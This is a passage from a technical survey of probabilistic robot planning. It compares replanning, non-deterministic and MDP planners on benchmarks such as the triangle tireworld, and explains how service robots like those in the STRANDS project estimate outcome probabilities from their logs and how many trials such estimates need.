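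In the competition, a server simulated the actions and reported each new state to the planner. Every planner had 15 minutes to complete 30 trials of each problem. In 14 of the 20 problems, the task was to stack blocks or deliver boxes, and a dropped block or a wrong turn caused a delay but never made the goal unreachable. The single-outcome version competed and succeeded in all 30 trials on 12 of these 14 problems. No other planner that worked without hand-written advice or learning did this on more than five. Yoon and colleagues later tested the all-outcomes version, which succeeded in every trial on all 14.

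Results on the other six problems were mixed. In one travel problem, an action had only a very small chance of taking effect, so the planner had to repeat it until it did. The single-outcome version considered only the most probable outcome, in which nothing happened, so it could not make progress and failed in all 30 trials. The all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30. In a driving problem, only one of two routes had spare tyres. Both versions reached the goal in only 7 of 30 trials, while one competitor reached it in all 30.

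Yoon and colleagues also ran the all-outcomes version on the problems from the 2006 competition. It had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains (families of similar problems), but its routes to the goal could be very long. In a ball-catching domain, it succeeded in 54 per cent of trials, compared with 23 per cent for the winner, but its successful trials took 588 actions on average, compared with 20 for the winner's.

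They attribute the good results to the speed of FF and to the choice of problems, most of which did not test what probabilities are useful for. They suggest that organisers use a replanner when designing problems, to make sure some are too hard for it.

### When replanning goes wrong

*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiébaux, 2007) defines a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems. A blog post by treszkai (2018), *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises the conditions. The goal must be reachable in more than one way, and the choice of action must affect which way the machine goes. There must also be a dead end that the machine can avoid, or make less likely, by choosing a different action, and the riskier action must have some chance of leading to the goal.

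Their simplest example is a person on a roof whose ladder has fallen down. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but ends in a fatal fall 40 per cent of the time. The single-outcome determinization leaves out the fall because a safe descent is more probable, so the planner recommends climbing down. The all-outcomes determinization includes the fall, but as a separate action that the planner does not choose, so it also recommends climbing down.

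Another method keeps the probabilities by giving each outcome with probability p a cost of −log p. Costs add along a plan while probabilities multiply, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to go exactly as written. Climbing costs −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help costs −log 1 = 0, so the planner now chooses to call. According to treszkai, this method still gives poor plans on many other problems.

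Mausam, Bertoli and Weld (2007), in *A Hybridized Planner for Stochastic Domains*, trace the fault to determinization, which separates an action's outcomes from each other. A classical planner therefore cannot reject an action with a good outcome for also having a bad one. A non-deterministic model also lacks probabilities, but it keeps an action's outcomes together, so a planner using it can detect that climbing, unlike calling for help, may be fatal.

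### The triangle tireworld on a map with six places

The triangle tireworld, another problem from Little and Thiébaux, has become a standard test for planners. A car has to drive from corner A to corner B of a triangular road map. Every move may cause a flat tyre, and the car can continue only if there is a spare where it stands. (In some versions the car can also carry one spare.) On this small map, an asterisk marks each place with a spare:

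```
            C*
          ↗    ↘
        L*      R*
      ↗    ↘  ↗    ↘
    A   →   M   →   B
```

Let each move cause a flat with probability 0.2. A flat on arrival at B does no harm. The direct route through M takes two moves but fails on one trip in five, because a flat at M leaves the car stranded. The outer route through L, C and R always succeeds, but it takes four moves and an average of 0.6 tyre changes.

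FF-Replan takes the direct route with either determinization, and so does a planner that uses −log p as the cost. The second planner prefers the direct route because the chance of avoiding a flat is 0.8² = 0.64 there and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 on the outer route. It counts a flat at L as just as bad as one at M, although the spare at L makes the flat there harmless.

One determinization, in which every move causes a flat, does work. In the experiments with reduced models, it kept the car on roads with spares. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) point out in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* that it gives the best policy for any size of triangle. On the small map, it makes M a dead end, which leaves only the outer route.

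A non-deterministic planner also takes the outer route, because the move to M may end in a dead end. It does not need to know how often tyres go flat. An MDP planner that maximises the probability of success makes the same choice for any flat rate above zero. If the MDP planner minimises expected cost instead, the modeller has to say how many moves a stranded car is worth. Let this number be D and the flat rate p. The expected costs are:

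```
direct route:  2 · (1 − p) + p · (1 + D)  =  2 − p + p · D
outer route:   4 + 3p
```

The outer route is better if D is greater than 4 + 2/p. This threshold is 14 moves for p = 0.2 and 44 moves for p = 0.05.

Replanners can recover some of the lost information by sampling. In *determinization in hindsight*, the planner draws random futures that fix the outcome of every action in advance. It solves each future with a classical planner and averages the resulting costs. On the map, a move to M strands the car in about a fifth of the sampled futures, so the average cost reflects the risk. The method is still too optimistic, because each plan is chosen with the future already known.

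It is also slow. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, speed it up by evaluating only actions that begin at least one of the sampled plans. They also describe a case where this shortcut fails. One action is certain to lead to the goal but needs an extra step, while several others each reach the goal at once with probability one half and otherwise lead to a dead end. With ten such risky actions, all ten fail in only one future out of 1,024. In every other future the classical planner picks a risky action that succeeds, so the safe action will probably not be evaluated.

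### Three planners in Freiburg

In *An Experimental Comparison of Classical, FOND and Probabilistic Planning* (2014), Hertle, Dornhege and colleagues at the University of Freiburg tested a replanner, a fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planner and an MDP planner on the same problems. The replanner used the classical planner Fast Downward with either the single-outcome or the all-outcomes determinization. The FOND planner, MyND, had up to 30 minutes to compute a strong cyclic plan in advance. The MDP planner, PROST, simulated possible futures for one second before each step.

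Hertle and colleagues ran each problem instance 100 times. They recorded the dead ends and the average score of the runs without one. Scores are negative and fall with every step, so a score closer to zero is better.

The three domains came from different research traditions. The triangle tireworld, with a flat rate of 0.2, gave the clearest result. The replanner's scores imply that its route on instance n has 2n moves. If none of the 2n − 1 stops on the way has a spare, the car gets stranded with probability 1 − 0.8^(2n − 1). This formula predicts the replanner's failures well:

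| Instance | Predicted dead ends per 100 runs | Replanner | MyND | PROST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 86.6 | 86 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 94.5 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 96.5 | 96 | no plan | 4 |
| 10 | 98.6 | 98 | no plan | 20 |
| 15 | 99.8 | 99 | no plan | 10 |

Both determinizations led to the same number of dead ends. MyND never stranded the car, but its planning time rose from 10 seconds on instance 6 to 78 seconds on instance 7, and from instance 8 on it found no plan within 30 minutes. PROST continued to instance 15, but on the eight instances that MyND could not solve, PROST stranded the car in 56 of 800 runs, or 7 per cent.

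The scores have to be read together with the dead ends. On instance 7, the replanner has the best average, −14, compared with −36 for PROST and −44 for MyND, but its average covers only the five runs in which the car arrived by luck.

In the satellite domain, a satellite has to photograph certain regions of the Earth, and bad weather can spoil a picture. There are no dead ends, because the satellite can always try again. The all-outcomes determinization ran out of memory. The single-outcome version keeps only the most probable result, which in bad weather is no usable picture, so Fast Downward found no proper plan while any of the regions was under cloud. On the last of the 20 instances, the average scores were −2871 for the replanner, −1144 for MyND and −814 for PROST.

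PROST scored better than MyND on 17 of the 20 satellite instances and equally well on one. Probabilities should help on this kind of problem, because without them MyND cannot distinguish a region that will probably clear soon from one that will probably stay cloudy. MyND's policies still get every picture eventually, but they may take many more steps.

PROST did worst in the household domain, where a service robot has to find objects, carry them to the right tables and wipe the tables. If an object falls to the floor, the robot cannot pick it up. The robot has to perform many actions before its score improves, but the heuristic PROST uses to judge states looks only a few steps ahead. From the fifth instance on, PROST did nothing useful. On the tenth it scored −2105, compared with −645 for MyND.

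MyND had no dead ends in this domain either, and it was faster than the replanner on every instance except the third. On the ninth instance it took 14 seconds, including planning time, while the single-outcome replanner took about 490.

When the replanner used the all-outcomes determinization, the robot reached a dead end in 20 to 88 of the 100 runs on every instance but the first. With the single-outcome determinization it never reached one, but only because failure happened to be the most probable result of each risky action, so Fast Downward's plans left those actions out. Driving through a door with the arms extended, for example, works 40 per cent of the time. If it worked 60 per cent of the time, the same determinization would treat it as certain to succeed.

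### Correct probabilities and one program per model

PROST received the same probabilities that the simulator used to draw the outcomes. The Freiburg comparison therefore measures how well each program plans in limited time, but not how much wrong probabilities would harm performance, which is the main worry of an engineer without reliable data.

On the six-place map, a wrong probability can make an MDP planner choose the worse route. Let a stranded car count as 20 moves, so that the outer route is better if the flat rate is above 12.5 per cent. If the true rate is 20 per cent but the engineer puts it at 5 per cent, a planner that minimises the expected number of moves takes the direct route. It then averages 5.8 moves instead of 4.6, and the car gets stranded on a fifth of trips. A non-deterministic planner would take the outer route. But it also does so if the true rate is 1 per cent, averaging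 about 4.0 moves when the direct route would average only 2.2.

The comparison also used only one program for each of the two richer models, so a program's weakness can look like a weakness of the model. PROST did poorly on the household problems because its heuristic looks only a few steps ahead, which MDPs do not require. Hertle and colleagues say that an entirely fair comparison is impossible because the three approaches offer different guarantees. They conclude that a richer model need not make planning slower on problems of realistic size. Their data support this, since the classical replanner was often the slowest of the three.

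### Two hybrid planners

Exact MDP solvers and non-deterministic planners have complementary weaknesses. If an MDP solver stops early, its policy may send the machine round in circles for ever, which makes the expected cost infinite. A non-deterministic planner can quickly find a policy that reaches the goal, but the policy may be needlessly expensive. HybPlan, the planner by Mausam and colleagues, combines an MDP solver called GPT with a non-deterministic planner called MBP:

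1. Run GPT for a short time, 25 seconds in most of the experiments.
2. Go through the states that the machine can reach. Use GPT's action in each state that GPT has solved or has updated more than 50 times, and MBP's action in all others.
3. If the combined policy leads into a dead end or an endless loop, replace the actions responsible with MBP's.
4. Estimate the expected cost of the policy, keep the best policy so far and return to step 1.

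HybPlan thus has a usable policy as soon as MBP does, and it improves this policy for as long as time and memory allow. On a medium-sized machine-shop problem, GPT alone took about 950 seconds to find its first policy with a finite cost. On six problems that were too large for GPT to finish, the best policies had these expected costs when memory ran out:

| Problem | GPT | MBP | HybPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
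| Rovers 5 | 55.4 | 67.0 | 48.2 |
| Rovers 2 | infinite | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| Machine shop 9 | 144.0 | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| Machine shop 6 | infinite | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Elevators 14 | infinite | 46.5 | 44.5 |
| Elevators 15 | infinite | 233.1 | 87.5 |

The gain over MBP ranges from nothing to more than 60 per cent. Not all of it comes from the probabilities, because MBP also ignores the costs of actions. A non-deterministic planner that took costs into account might achieve part of the same gain.

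HybPlan has no advantage over GPT if there is time to run GPT to the end. HybPlan also depends on a strong cyclic plan. Where none exists, as on the small grid, it reports that the problem has no solution. Mausam and colleagues suggest using weak plans in such cases.

Camacho, Muise and McIlraith (2016), in *From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning*, add probabilities to a non-deterministic planner, PRP. Their planner, ProbPRP, looks for a policy with a high probability of success. A strong cyclic plan succeeds with probability 1, as the proof for the small grid showed, so where one exists, ProbPRP can find a best policy without using the probabilities.

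To find such plans, PRP repeatedly calls a classical planner on the all-outcomes determinization. Unlike FF-Replan, it does this before the machine starts, and it checks every outcome the classical plan leaves out. On the six-place map, the first plan is to drive from A through M to B. PRP then checks what happens after a flat at M and finds a dead end, so it forbids driving to M from A or L and starts again. The next plan follows the outer route. After a flat at L, C or R, the car can change the tyre and rejoin the plan, so the policy covers every state the car can reach.

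ProbPRP uses the probabilities in two further ways. First, it gives each outcome a penalty of −log p, so that it favors plans that rely on likely outcomes. On the three largest problems in a box-delivery domain, this reduced the average length of a run from more than 1,000 actions to about 160. Second, it makes a final pass that lifts the ban on risky actions in states where the machine has no safe option.

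The final pass matters for problems with unavoidable dead ends. On seven problems with exploding blocks, ProbPRP's success rate equalled the best known rate on three and was one percentage point lower on two. On the other two, its success rate was 54 per cent where 62 per cent was possible, and 86 per cent where another planner had achieved 98 per cent. ProbPRP does not guarantee the best policy for such problems.

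Camacho and colleagues compared ProbPRP with RFF, which won the 2008 competition. RFF combines plans for a determinized problem until they cover most of what is likely to happen. Both planners solved the triangle tireworld perfectly when the chance of a flat tire was the usual 50 per cent. When Camacho and colleagues lowered it to 45 per cent, RFF's success rate fell to 1 per cent or less on problems 4 to 10, while ProbPRP still found strong cyclic plans.

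RFF probably fails when flats become rarer because it plans with the most probable outcome. At exactly 50 per cent the two outcomes tie, and RFF may happen to plan for the flat, which leads it to the outer route. At 45 per cent it plans for no flat and takes a route without spares. An engineer would need records of nearly 400 moves to estimate a rate of this size to within 5 percentage points, so small errors in the estimate could easily change the route such a planner takes. An MDP planner that considers both outcomes and maximises the chance of success would choose the outer route at either rate.

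### Planners from 2024 to 2026

Results from PR2, the successor to PRP, show that MyND's failure from instance 8 on was a limit of that program and not of non-deterministic planning. *PRP Rebooted* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2023) compared PR2 with four other planners, including MyND, on 800 problems from 18 domains. Each planner had an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. PR2 solved all 40 triangle tireworld problems, while MyND solved seven, the same number as in Freiburg.

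Muise and colleagues score each domain by the share of its problems that a planner solves, so the highest possible total for the 18 domains is 18. PR2 scored 17.75, PRP 13.65 and MyND 10.33. PR2 follows the same basic procedure as PRP but does more to avoid dead ends. Before it accepts a classical plan, it checks whether a single unexpected outcome anywhere along the plan would lead to a dead end. It also steers the classical planner away from actions that it may have to forbid. PR2 solved only 8 of the 40 tireworld problems without the check and 11 without the steering.

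The triangle tireworld is still difficult for recent MDP planners. *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024), which presents a new MDP solver, uses a variant that gives the car a head start, because the difficulty of the original grows exponentially from one problem to the next. The solver treats a dead end as a cost of 500, a number that a modeller has to choose.

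*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) improves UCT, the search method on which PROST's algorithm builds. UCT runs many simulations from the current state and spends most of its time on the actions that have turned out well so far. The new planner, LAMP, also aims for landmarks, conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. It did significantly better than standard UCT on 11 of 29 problems of the kind Little and Thiébaux called interesting. On the triangle tireworld, however, aiming for landmarks can put the car on an unsafe road and lower the planner's success rate.

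*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) describes a planner whose policy depends on the scale of the rewards. In an ordinary MDP, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this planner treats the size of the rewards as a measure of how strongly the modeller prefers one result to another. On the triangle tireworld, the scale therefore affects how it weighs a fast but risky route against a slow but safe one. Its users need meaningful rewards as well as calibrated probabilities.

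These results suggest that, on road maps like this one, a non-deterministic planner can now find a safe route at sizes that MDP planners have trouble with. They do not rank the two approaches, because Muise and colleagues tested PR2 only against other non-deterministic planners, and LAMP's results are success rates relative to another MDP planner. Muise and colleagues also count a problem as solved once a planner has found any strong cyclic plan, however long the plan would take to carry out.

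This advantage comes from good search methods and is not guaranteed. Pineda and Zilberstein note that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPTIME-complete for compactly described MDPs, and the same is true for strong plans. Leaving out the probabilities therefore does not make the hardest problems easier in principle. In practice, it lets a planner stop at the first policy sure to reach the goal, whereas an MDP solver must keep comparing that policy with better ones.

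## Service robots that learn outcome probabilities from their logs

In the Freiburg comparison, PROST planned with the same probabilities that the simulator used to draw outcomes. Robots in real buildings have to estimate these probabilities, and the obvious source is their own records of past successes and failures. STRANDS, a European project on robots that work for weeks without an engineer's help, took this approach. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge et al., 2016) describes four deployments, two with the security company G4S and two in a care home in Vienna. The robots checked fire exits, guided visitors and displayed the day's menu. In total, they worked for 104 days, drove 116 kilometres and completed 8,444 tasks.

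### What the robots recorded

Each robot navigated using a *topological map*, a graph whose nodes are useful places, such as a desk or either side of a door, and whose edges are direct routes between them. Every time a robot drove along an edge, its software recorded whether the robot reached the next node and how long it took.

Failures were frequent enough to provide plenty of data. In the two deployments of 2015, the robots drove 68 kilometres and made 2,288 attempts to recover from a navigation failure, about one every 30 metres:

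| Failure | Recovery | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path found | wait and retry, reverse, or ask for help | 1,700 | 42% |
| Bumper pressed | ask someone to push the robot clear | 325 | 54% |
| Stuck on carpet | command a higher speed | 263 | 6% |

Hawes and colleagues count a recovery as successful if no other failure follows within one minute or one metre. One incident can include several unsuccessful attempts, so the table does not show how often a drive fails.

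That rate depends on what counts as a failure. Hanheide, in *Long-Term Autonomy*, reproduces a page from the project's work on navigation in offices, where the researchers did not count a drive as failed if a person helped the robot. The predicted success rate is therefore the probability of arriving with help if necessary, and it was higher during working hours, when more people were around to help. An engineer who wants to know how often the robot will bother people needs a different count from the same log.

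### From a log to a Markov decision process

Since success depends on the time of day, a single average for each edge is too crude. But separate estimates for each hour of the week would divide the records among 168 groups. The STRANDS robots used a method called FreMEn (Frequency Map Enhancement), which assumes that the success rate is an average plus a few regular cycles, such as a daily and a weekly one. Hanheide's slides give the calculation. Let a be 1 for a success at time t and 0 for a failure. After each new record, the software updates the average μ and, for each candidate cycle with frequency ω, two further numbers:

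```
μ  ←  (n · μ + a) / (n + 1)
α  ←  (n · α + a · e^(−iωt)) / (n + 1)
β  ←  (n · β + μ · e^(−iωt)) / (n + 1)
n  ←  n + 1
```

Here n is the number of records so far, α measures how closely the successes follow the cycle, and β is roughly what α would be if success did not depend on time. If the robot works only by day, its successes and failures all fall in the daytime, so α − β stays near zero. The software keeps the cycles with the largest differences and adds them to the average. In *Now or later?*, Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues (2015) found that a model of this kind predicted the outcomes of drives in two offices better than one that did not account for time.

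The predictions are less reliable at hours without records. In the Vienna care home, a robot that worked only from 9 am to 6 pm also learned when people would use its information screen. The screen in the cafeteria was busy at four times of day, probably mealtimes, so the model predicted that the cafeteria would be busy every two or three hours through the night.

Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, turn such predictions into an MDP. For a given starting time, each edge gets a probability for every node where the robot may end up, a probability of getting stuck, and an expected travel time. In one example, a robot driving at 9 am reaches its target with probability 0.7, ends up at a different node with probability 0.2 and gets stuck with probability 0.1. At lunchtime, when the area is crowded, the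 probability of getting stuck rises to 0.4. The probabilities stay fixed while the robot carries out the plan, which is reasonable for a task that takes a few minutes.

Locked doors need different treatment because retrying does not help, as with the oily parts that the gripper could never hold. Retries also distort the log. Suppose a door is locked on one day in ten, and the robot visits it once a day for 100 days, trying 20 times before giving up when it is locked. The log then contains 90 successes and 200 failures, a success rate of 31 per cent per try, although the robot gets through on 90 per cent of days.

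Lacerda and colleagues avoid useless retries by adding a variable for each door, with the values unknown, open and closed. The robot has to check a door before driving through it. If it finds the door closed, the door stays closed in the model for the rest of the task, so the policy goes on to something else. For buildings where people may close a door that the robot found open, a variant of the model resets "open" to "unknown" once the robot has moved on.

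### What the policies guarantee

The planner optimises three objectives in strict order of priority. It first maximises the probability of completing the whole task, then maximises how much of the task the robot completes if it cannot complete everything, and finally minimises the expected time. It also computes the probability of success and the expected duration of the task along with the policy.

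One test problem is an office with six rooms. The robot must visit three of them without passing through a node where it might block a fire exit. On the direct route, it drifts to that node with probability 0.2, so the policy takes a detour. Each door is open with probability 0.9, which gives a success rate of 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent. The expected time is 17.3 seconds overall, 18.3 if the robot succeeds and 14.6 if it does not, because a robot that finds a door closed has less left to do.

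Lacerda and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration. A list of possible outcomes would have been enough to choose the detour, as with the outer route on the six-place map, because the choice does not depend on the probabilities. The 72.9 per cent figure would let the robot's users know what to expect, but it requires a measured rate for the doors.

With estimated probabilities, the strict order of priority can cause needless detours. Suppose two corridors both have a true success rate of 99 per cent, and the robot has driven through each 200 times. The two estimates will typically differ by about one percentage point by chance. The planner will choose the corridor with the higher estimate, even if it is twice as long. Allowing a small tolerance before the first aim overrides the third would prevent this. Lacerda and colleagues mention such a tolerance but expect it to make little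 difference to their results. That expectation is more plausible for exact probabilities than for estimates.

Robots used this kind of model for more than eight months of combined operation. The largest site, an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, England, covered over 2,000 square metres and had 94 nodes and four doors that someone had to hold open. The robot there collected objects from one person and delivered them to another. Building and solving the MDP, which had 10,976 states, took less than seven seconds, fast enough to plan each task when it arises.

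The paper does not report how many deliveries succeeded, so it does not show whether the computed guarantees were accurate. For a predicted success rate of 72.9 per cent, 100 deliveries would test the prediction to within about 9 percentage points. The STRANDS results do not isolate the benefit of the MDP. The longest run without an engineer rose from 7 days in 2014 to 28 days in 2015, but Hawes and colleagues attribute this to more robust software.

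Hanheide's slides include a comparison for a related use of FreMEn, predicting how a room will look at a given hour. A robot needed 12 recoveries on 20 weekday patrols with predicted maps and 21 on 20 patrols with a map that did not predict changes. If the maps were equally good and failures were independent, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in six. The robot needed only one recovery on 20 weekend patrols, when little changed in the office.

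A robot with a deadline needs to know how much its travel times vary, not just their average. In *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (2017), Lacerda, Parker and Hawes give the example of a drive that takes 15 seconds four times in five and 90 seconds otherwise, when many people are about. The average is 30 seconds, but a robot that has to arrive within a minute is late one time in five. Their planner therefore uses the whole distribution of travel times. They wrote the distributions in their example by hand, but suggest that a real robot could get them by grouping its logged times into a few typical values.

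### Probabilities without measurements

ROSPlan is a widely available planning framework for robots that run on the Robot Operating System. It had no support for planners that use probabilities until 2019, when Canal, Cashmore and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Planning for Robotics with ROSPlan*, added it. They tested it on a robot without an arm that fetches printed documents in an office. The robot drives to one of three printers and asks a passer-by to put the pages on its tray. The printer may be busy, or nobody may be there to help:

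| Printer | Busy | Someone nearby | Free with someone nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| P2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| P3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The last column is the product of the chance that the printer is free and the chance that someone is nearby. Canal and colleagues report no measurements to support the values in the first two columns. They drew the test situations from the same probabilities and simulated the presence of helpers even when the robot drove through a real office, so the planner's probabilities were correct by construction, as in Freiburg.

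They compared PROST with Metric-FF, a classical planner that replanned after each failure. Each planner had five runs in each of three situations. In the first, only printer P1 was usable. Metric-FF sent the robot to the other two printers first and replanned four times on average, while PROST tried P1 first. In the second, nothing unexpected happened, and Metric-FF was faster. In 500 simulated runs of a further problem, Metric-FF always chose P2, which had the shortest route. PROST began with P1 in 66 per cent of runs, P2 in 23 per cent and P3 in 11 per cent. An exact solution would normally give the same first choice every time, so this spread probably comes from PROST's random sampling.

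The preference for P1 depends on the 0.9 probability that someone is near it. If someone were there only 30 per cent of the time, the chance of finding P1 free and a helper nearby would be 0.15, less than half the chance at P2. Canal and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities have to match the real world and are often hard to obtain.

### How many trials an estimate needs

The simplest case is an action that has never failed. If its failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, which is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the robot needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,700 trials in total for the same bound.

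To estimate a rate instead of bounding it, an engineer can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any success rate. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of independent trials satisfies

```
n  ≥  ln(2/δ) / (2 · ε²)
```

At 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the inequality gives 185 trials for an error of 0.1, 738 for 0.05 and about 18,400 for 0.01. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many trials. The inequality is conservative because it also covers a rate of one half, where results vary most. For a failure rate near 10 per cent, the usual normal approximation gives about 3,500 trials for an error of 0.01.

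An error of 0.01 is too large for rare failures, since an estimate of 1 per cent could mean anything from 0 to 2 per cent. The relative error matters more, and it depends mainly on how many failures the log contains. About 15 failures are enough to estimate the rate to within half of its value, and about 380 are enough to estimate it to within a tenth. If an action fails 1 per cent of the time, the robot needs about 38,000 trials to record 380 failures.

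These numbers apply to each probability in the model. Connecting the 94 nodes in Milton Keynes takes at least 93 two-way links, or 186 edges if each direction counts separately. At 18,400 trials per edge, that is 3.4 million drives. If an edge is 10 metres long on average, the 116 kilometres of the STRANDS deployments correspond to 11,600 drives, or about 60 per edge on a map of this size. By Hoeffding's inequality, 60 drives are enough to estimate a probability to within 18 percentage points.

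The total would be far higher if every state-action pair needed its own estimate. The delivery MDP has 10,976 states because its states also describe the doors and the parcel. Pairs can share data if they differ only in variables that do not affect the outcome. A parcel in the basket probably does not affect the outcome of a drive along a corridor, so drives with and without one can count towards the same estimate. In Lacerda and colleagues' model, the outcome of a drive depends only on the edge and the time.

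The Tumato factory robot's three uncertain actions give 16 combinations of state and action. Bounding the failure probability at 1 in 1,000 for each combination would take 48,000 trials without a failure. If battery level, load and belt don't affect these probabilities, the trials for each action can be pooled, and three estimates from 9,000 failure-free trials are enough. An engineer can check this assumption by comparing failure rates in the log. If 12 of 200 drives fail with a load and 4 of 200 fail without one, the difference is just large enough to cast doubt on pooling them.

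### How small errors grow

At a failure rate of 1 per cent per step, a 50-step plan with no way to recover succeeds about 61 per cent of the time, as in the earlier table for fault tolerant plans. At 2 per cent, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. An estimate to within 0.01, even one based on 18,400 trials, is therefore not precise enough for such a plan. Recovery reduces the difference: if the robot can make one recovery attempt after each failure, and the attempt works 42 per cent of the time, as it did for the most common failure in STRANDS, the success rates become 75 and 56 per cent.

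The *simulation lemma* gives a general limit on this growth. Take the true MDP and an estimated one with the same states and actions, and let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of next states after any action. For an action that either works or fails, this is the difference between the two failure rates. For every policy and every task with a limit of H steps,

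```
| true success rate − estimated success rate |  ≤  H · ε
```

We can prove this by replacing the estimated model with the true one for the first step, then for the first two steps, and so on. Each replacement changes the distribution over next states by at most ε. Because the chance of success from any state lies between 0 and 1, the success rate also changes by at most ε. After H replacements, only the true model is left, so the total change is at most H · ε. For the 50-step plan, the bound is 0.5 and the actual difference is 0.24.

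A similar bound holds for MDPs with a discount factor γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two values of a policy differ by at most γ · ε / (1 − γ)². This bound is very loose when γ is close to 1, because errors can then accumulate over many steps.

The lemma also implies that the policy with the highest success rate in the estimated model has a true success rate at most 2 · H · ε below that of the best policy. The estimate may be up to H · ε too high for the chosen policy and up to H · ε too low for the best one.

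These are worst cases, in which all the errors are in the same direction. For the lemma to guarantee that a 50-step forecast is accurate to within 5 percentage points, ε must be 0.001, which requires 1.8 million trials per action by Hoeffding's inequality. But if the 50 steps are drives along 50 different edges, each with a failure rate near 1 per cent, the errors partly cancel. About 280 drives along each edge, or 14,000 in all, then give the same accuracy at 95 per cent confidence.

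Errors cancel less when a planner selects a route because its estimate is high. Suppose that ten routes all have a true success rate of 90 per cent and the robot has tried each 50 times. The best-looking route will show about 96 per cent on average, and the planner will report this as its guarantee. Fresh trials of the chosen route would correct the figure. Lacerda and colleagues' planner treats its estimates as exact, and a conference poster by Lacerda and colleagues lists uncertain models as further work. (Some planners accept a range for each probability instead.)

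### Outcomes missing from the log

The lemma gives no bound when the number of steps is unlimited. A robot that patrols forever with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is certain to fail eventually, but an estimated rate of zero would predict that it never fails. Mistaking a very small rate for zero is therefore the most dangerous estimation error.

Suppose the part-fetching robot's engineer logs 50 pick-ups from the shelf without a rim. At a drop rate of 2 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance that the log contains no drops. If the engineer then uses the observed frequencies, the model will give drops a probability of zero. The planner will find that the gripper always succeeds in the end and never breaks the rule against parts on the floor. Both guarantees are false, and a planner with a hand-written list of outcomes that included drops would have avoided them without any data.

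To include outcomes missing from the log, designers can list the possible outcomes first and use the log only to estimate their probabilities. A simple method adds one to the count of every listed outcome. With 46 successful grips, 4 misses and no drops, the estimates become 47/53, 5/53 and 1/53, so a drop has a probability of 1.9 per cent. The added one is a convention rather than a measurement, and it can make the estimate too low. After 3,000 pick-ups without a drop, the method gives 0.03 per cent, although the data only rule out rates above 0.1 per cent. For dangerous outcomes that have not occurred in n attempts, the upper bound of 3/n is a safer choice.

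Models that add periodic waves to an average success probability can also rule out failure. The sum can exceed 1, so the software has to cap it. If the cap is exactly 1, the MDP contains no failures for an edge at hours when the sum reaches the cap, and a planner may treat the edge as perfectly safe at those hours. A cap slightly below 1 keeps the probability of failure above zero.

Some outcomes are missing from both the log and the list. The *Good–Turing estimate* gives a rough idea of how likely they are. The chance that the next trial produces a new kind of outcome is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 2,000 drives include five kinds of failure that occurred once each, the chance of a new kind on the next drive is about 0.25 per cent. Lacerda and colleagues' model has a general "stuck" state, which can represent such outcomes if they leave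 the robot unable to continue, but not if they endanger someone while the robot keeps driving.

### Starting from an expert's guess

Before there is a log, an engineer can ask people who know the building or the machine to estimate the probabilities. The engineer can then combine their estimate with later data by treating it as the result of imaginary trials. Suppose a technician expects 1 drive in 20 to fail and is as confident as if they had seen 40 drives, 2 of them failures. If the robot then fails on 20 of its first 200 drives, the combined estimate is 22/240, or 9.2 per cent, close to the observed 10 per cent. If the technician had been as confident as if they had seen 4,000 drives, the combined estimate would be 5.2 per cent, still close to their original 5 per cent.

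The confidence claimed for a guess therefore matters as much as the guess itself, and an overconfident guess can outweigh months of records. The same applies to a figure from a manufacturer's manual or a language model. An engineer can test a source by comparing many of its forecasts with what happens. Actions forecast to succeed nine times in ten should succeed about that often.

### Correlated failures and drift

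All the sample sizes above assume independent trials, but failures in a building often share a cause. A table in the wrong place can block every drive through a room until someone moves it. If there are m trials a day and any two on the same day have a correlation of ρ, n trials give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ) independent ones. With 100 drives a day and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 drives over 30 days are equivalent to about 275 independent drives. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

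Failures at different places can also be correlated. The success rate of 72.9 per cent for the office with three doors assumes that each door is open or closed independently of the others. If a caretaker locks all three on the same days, the robot succeeds on 90 per cent of days. If no two are ever locked on the same day, it succeeds on only 70 per cent. The engineer cannot distinguish these cases from each door's success rate alone, so he or she also has to record which doors were closed at the same time.

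If a robot finds one door locked and has learned that the others are usually locked on the same days, it can change its plan before driving to them. *Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments Estimating Patterns in Traversability Changes* describes a planner that uses what the robot has observed in some places to predict whether it can get through others.

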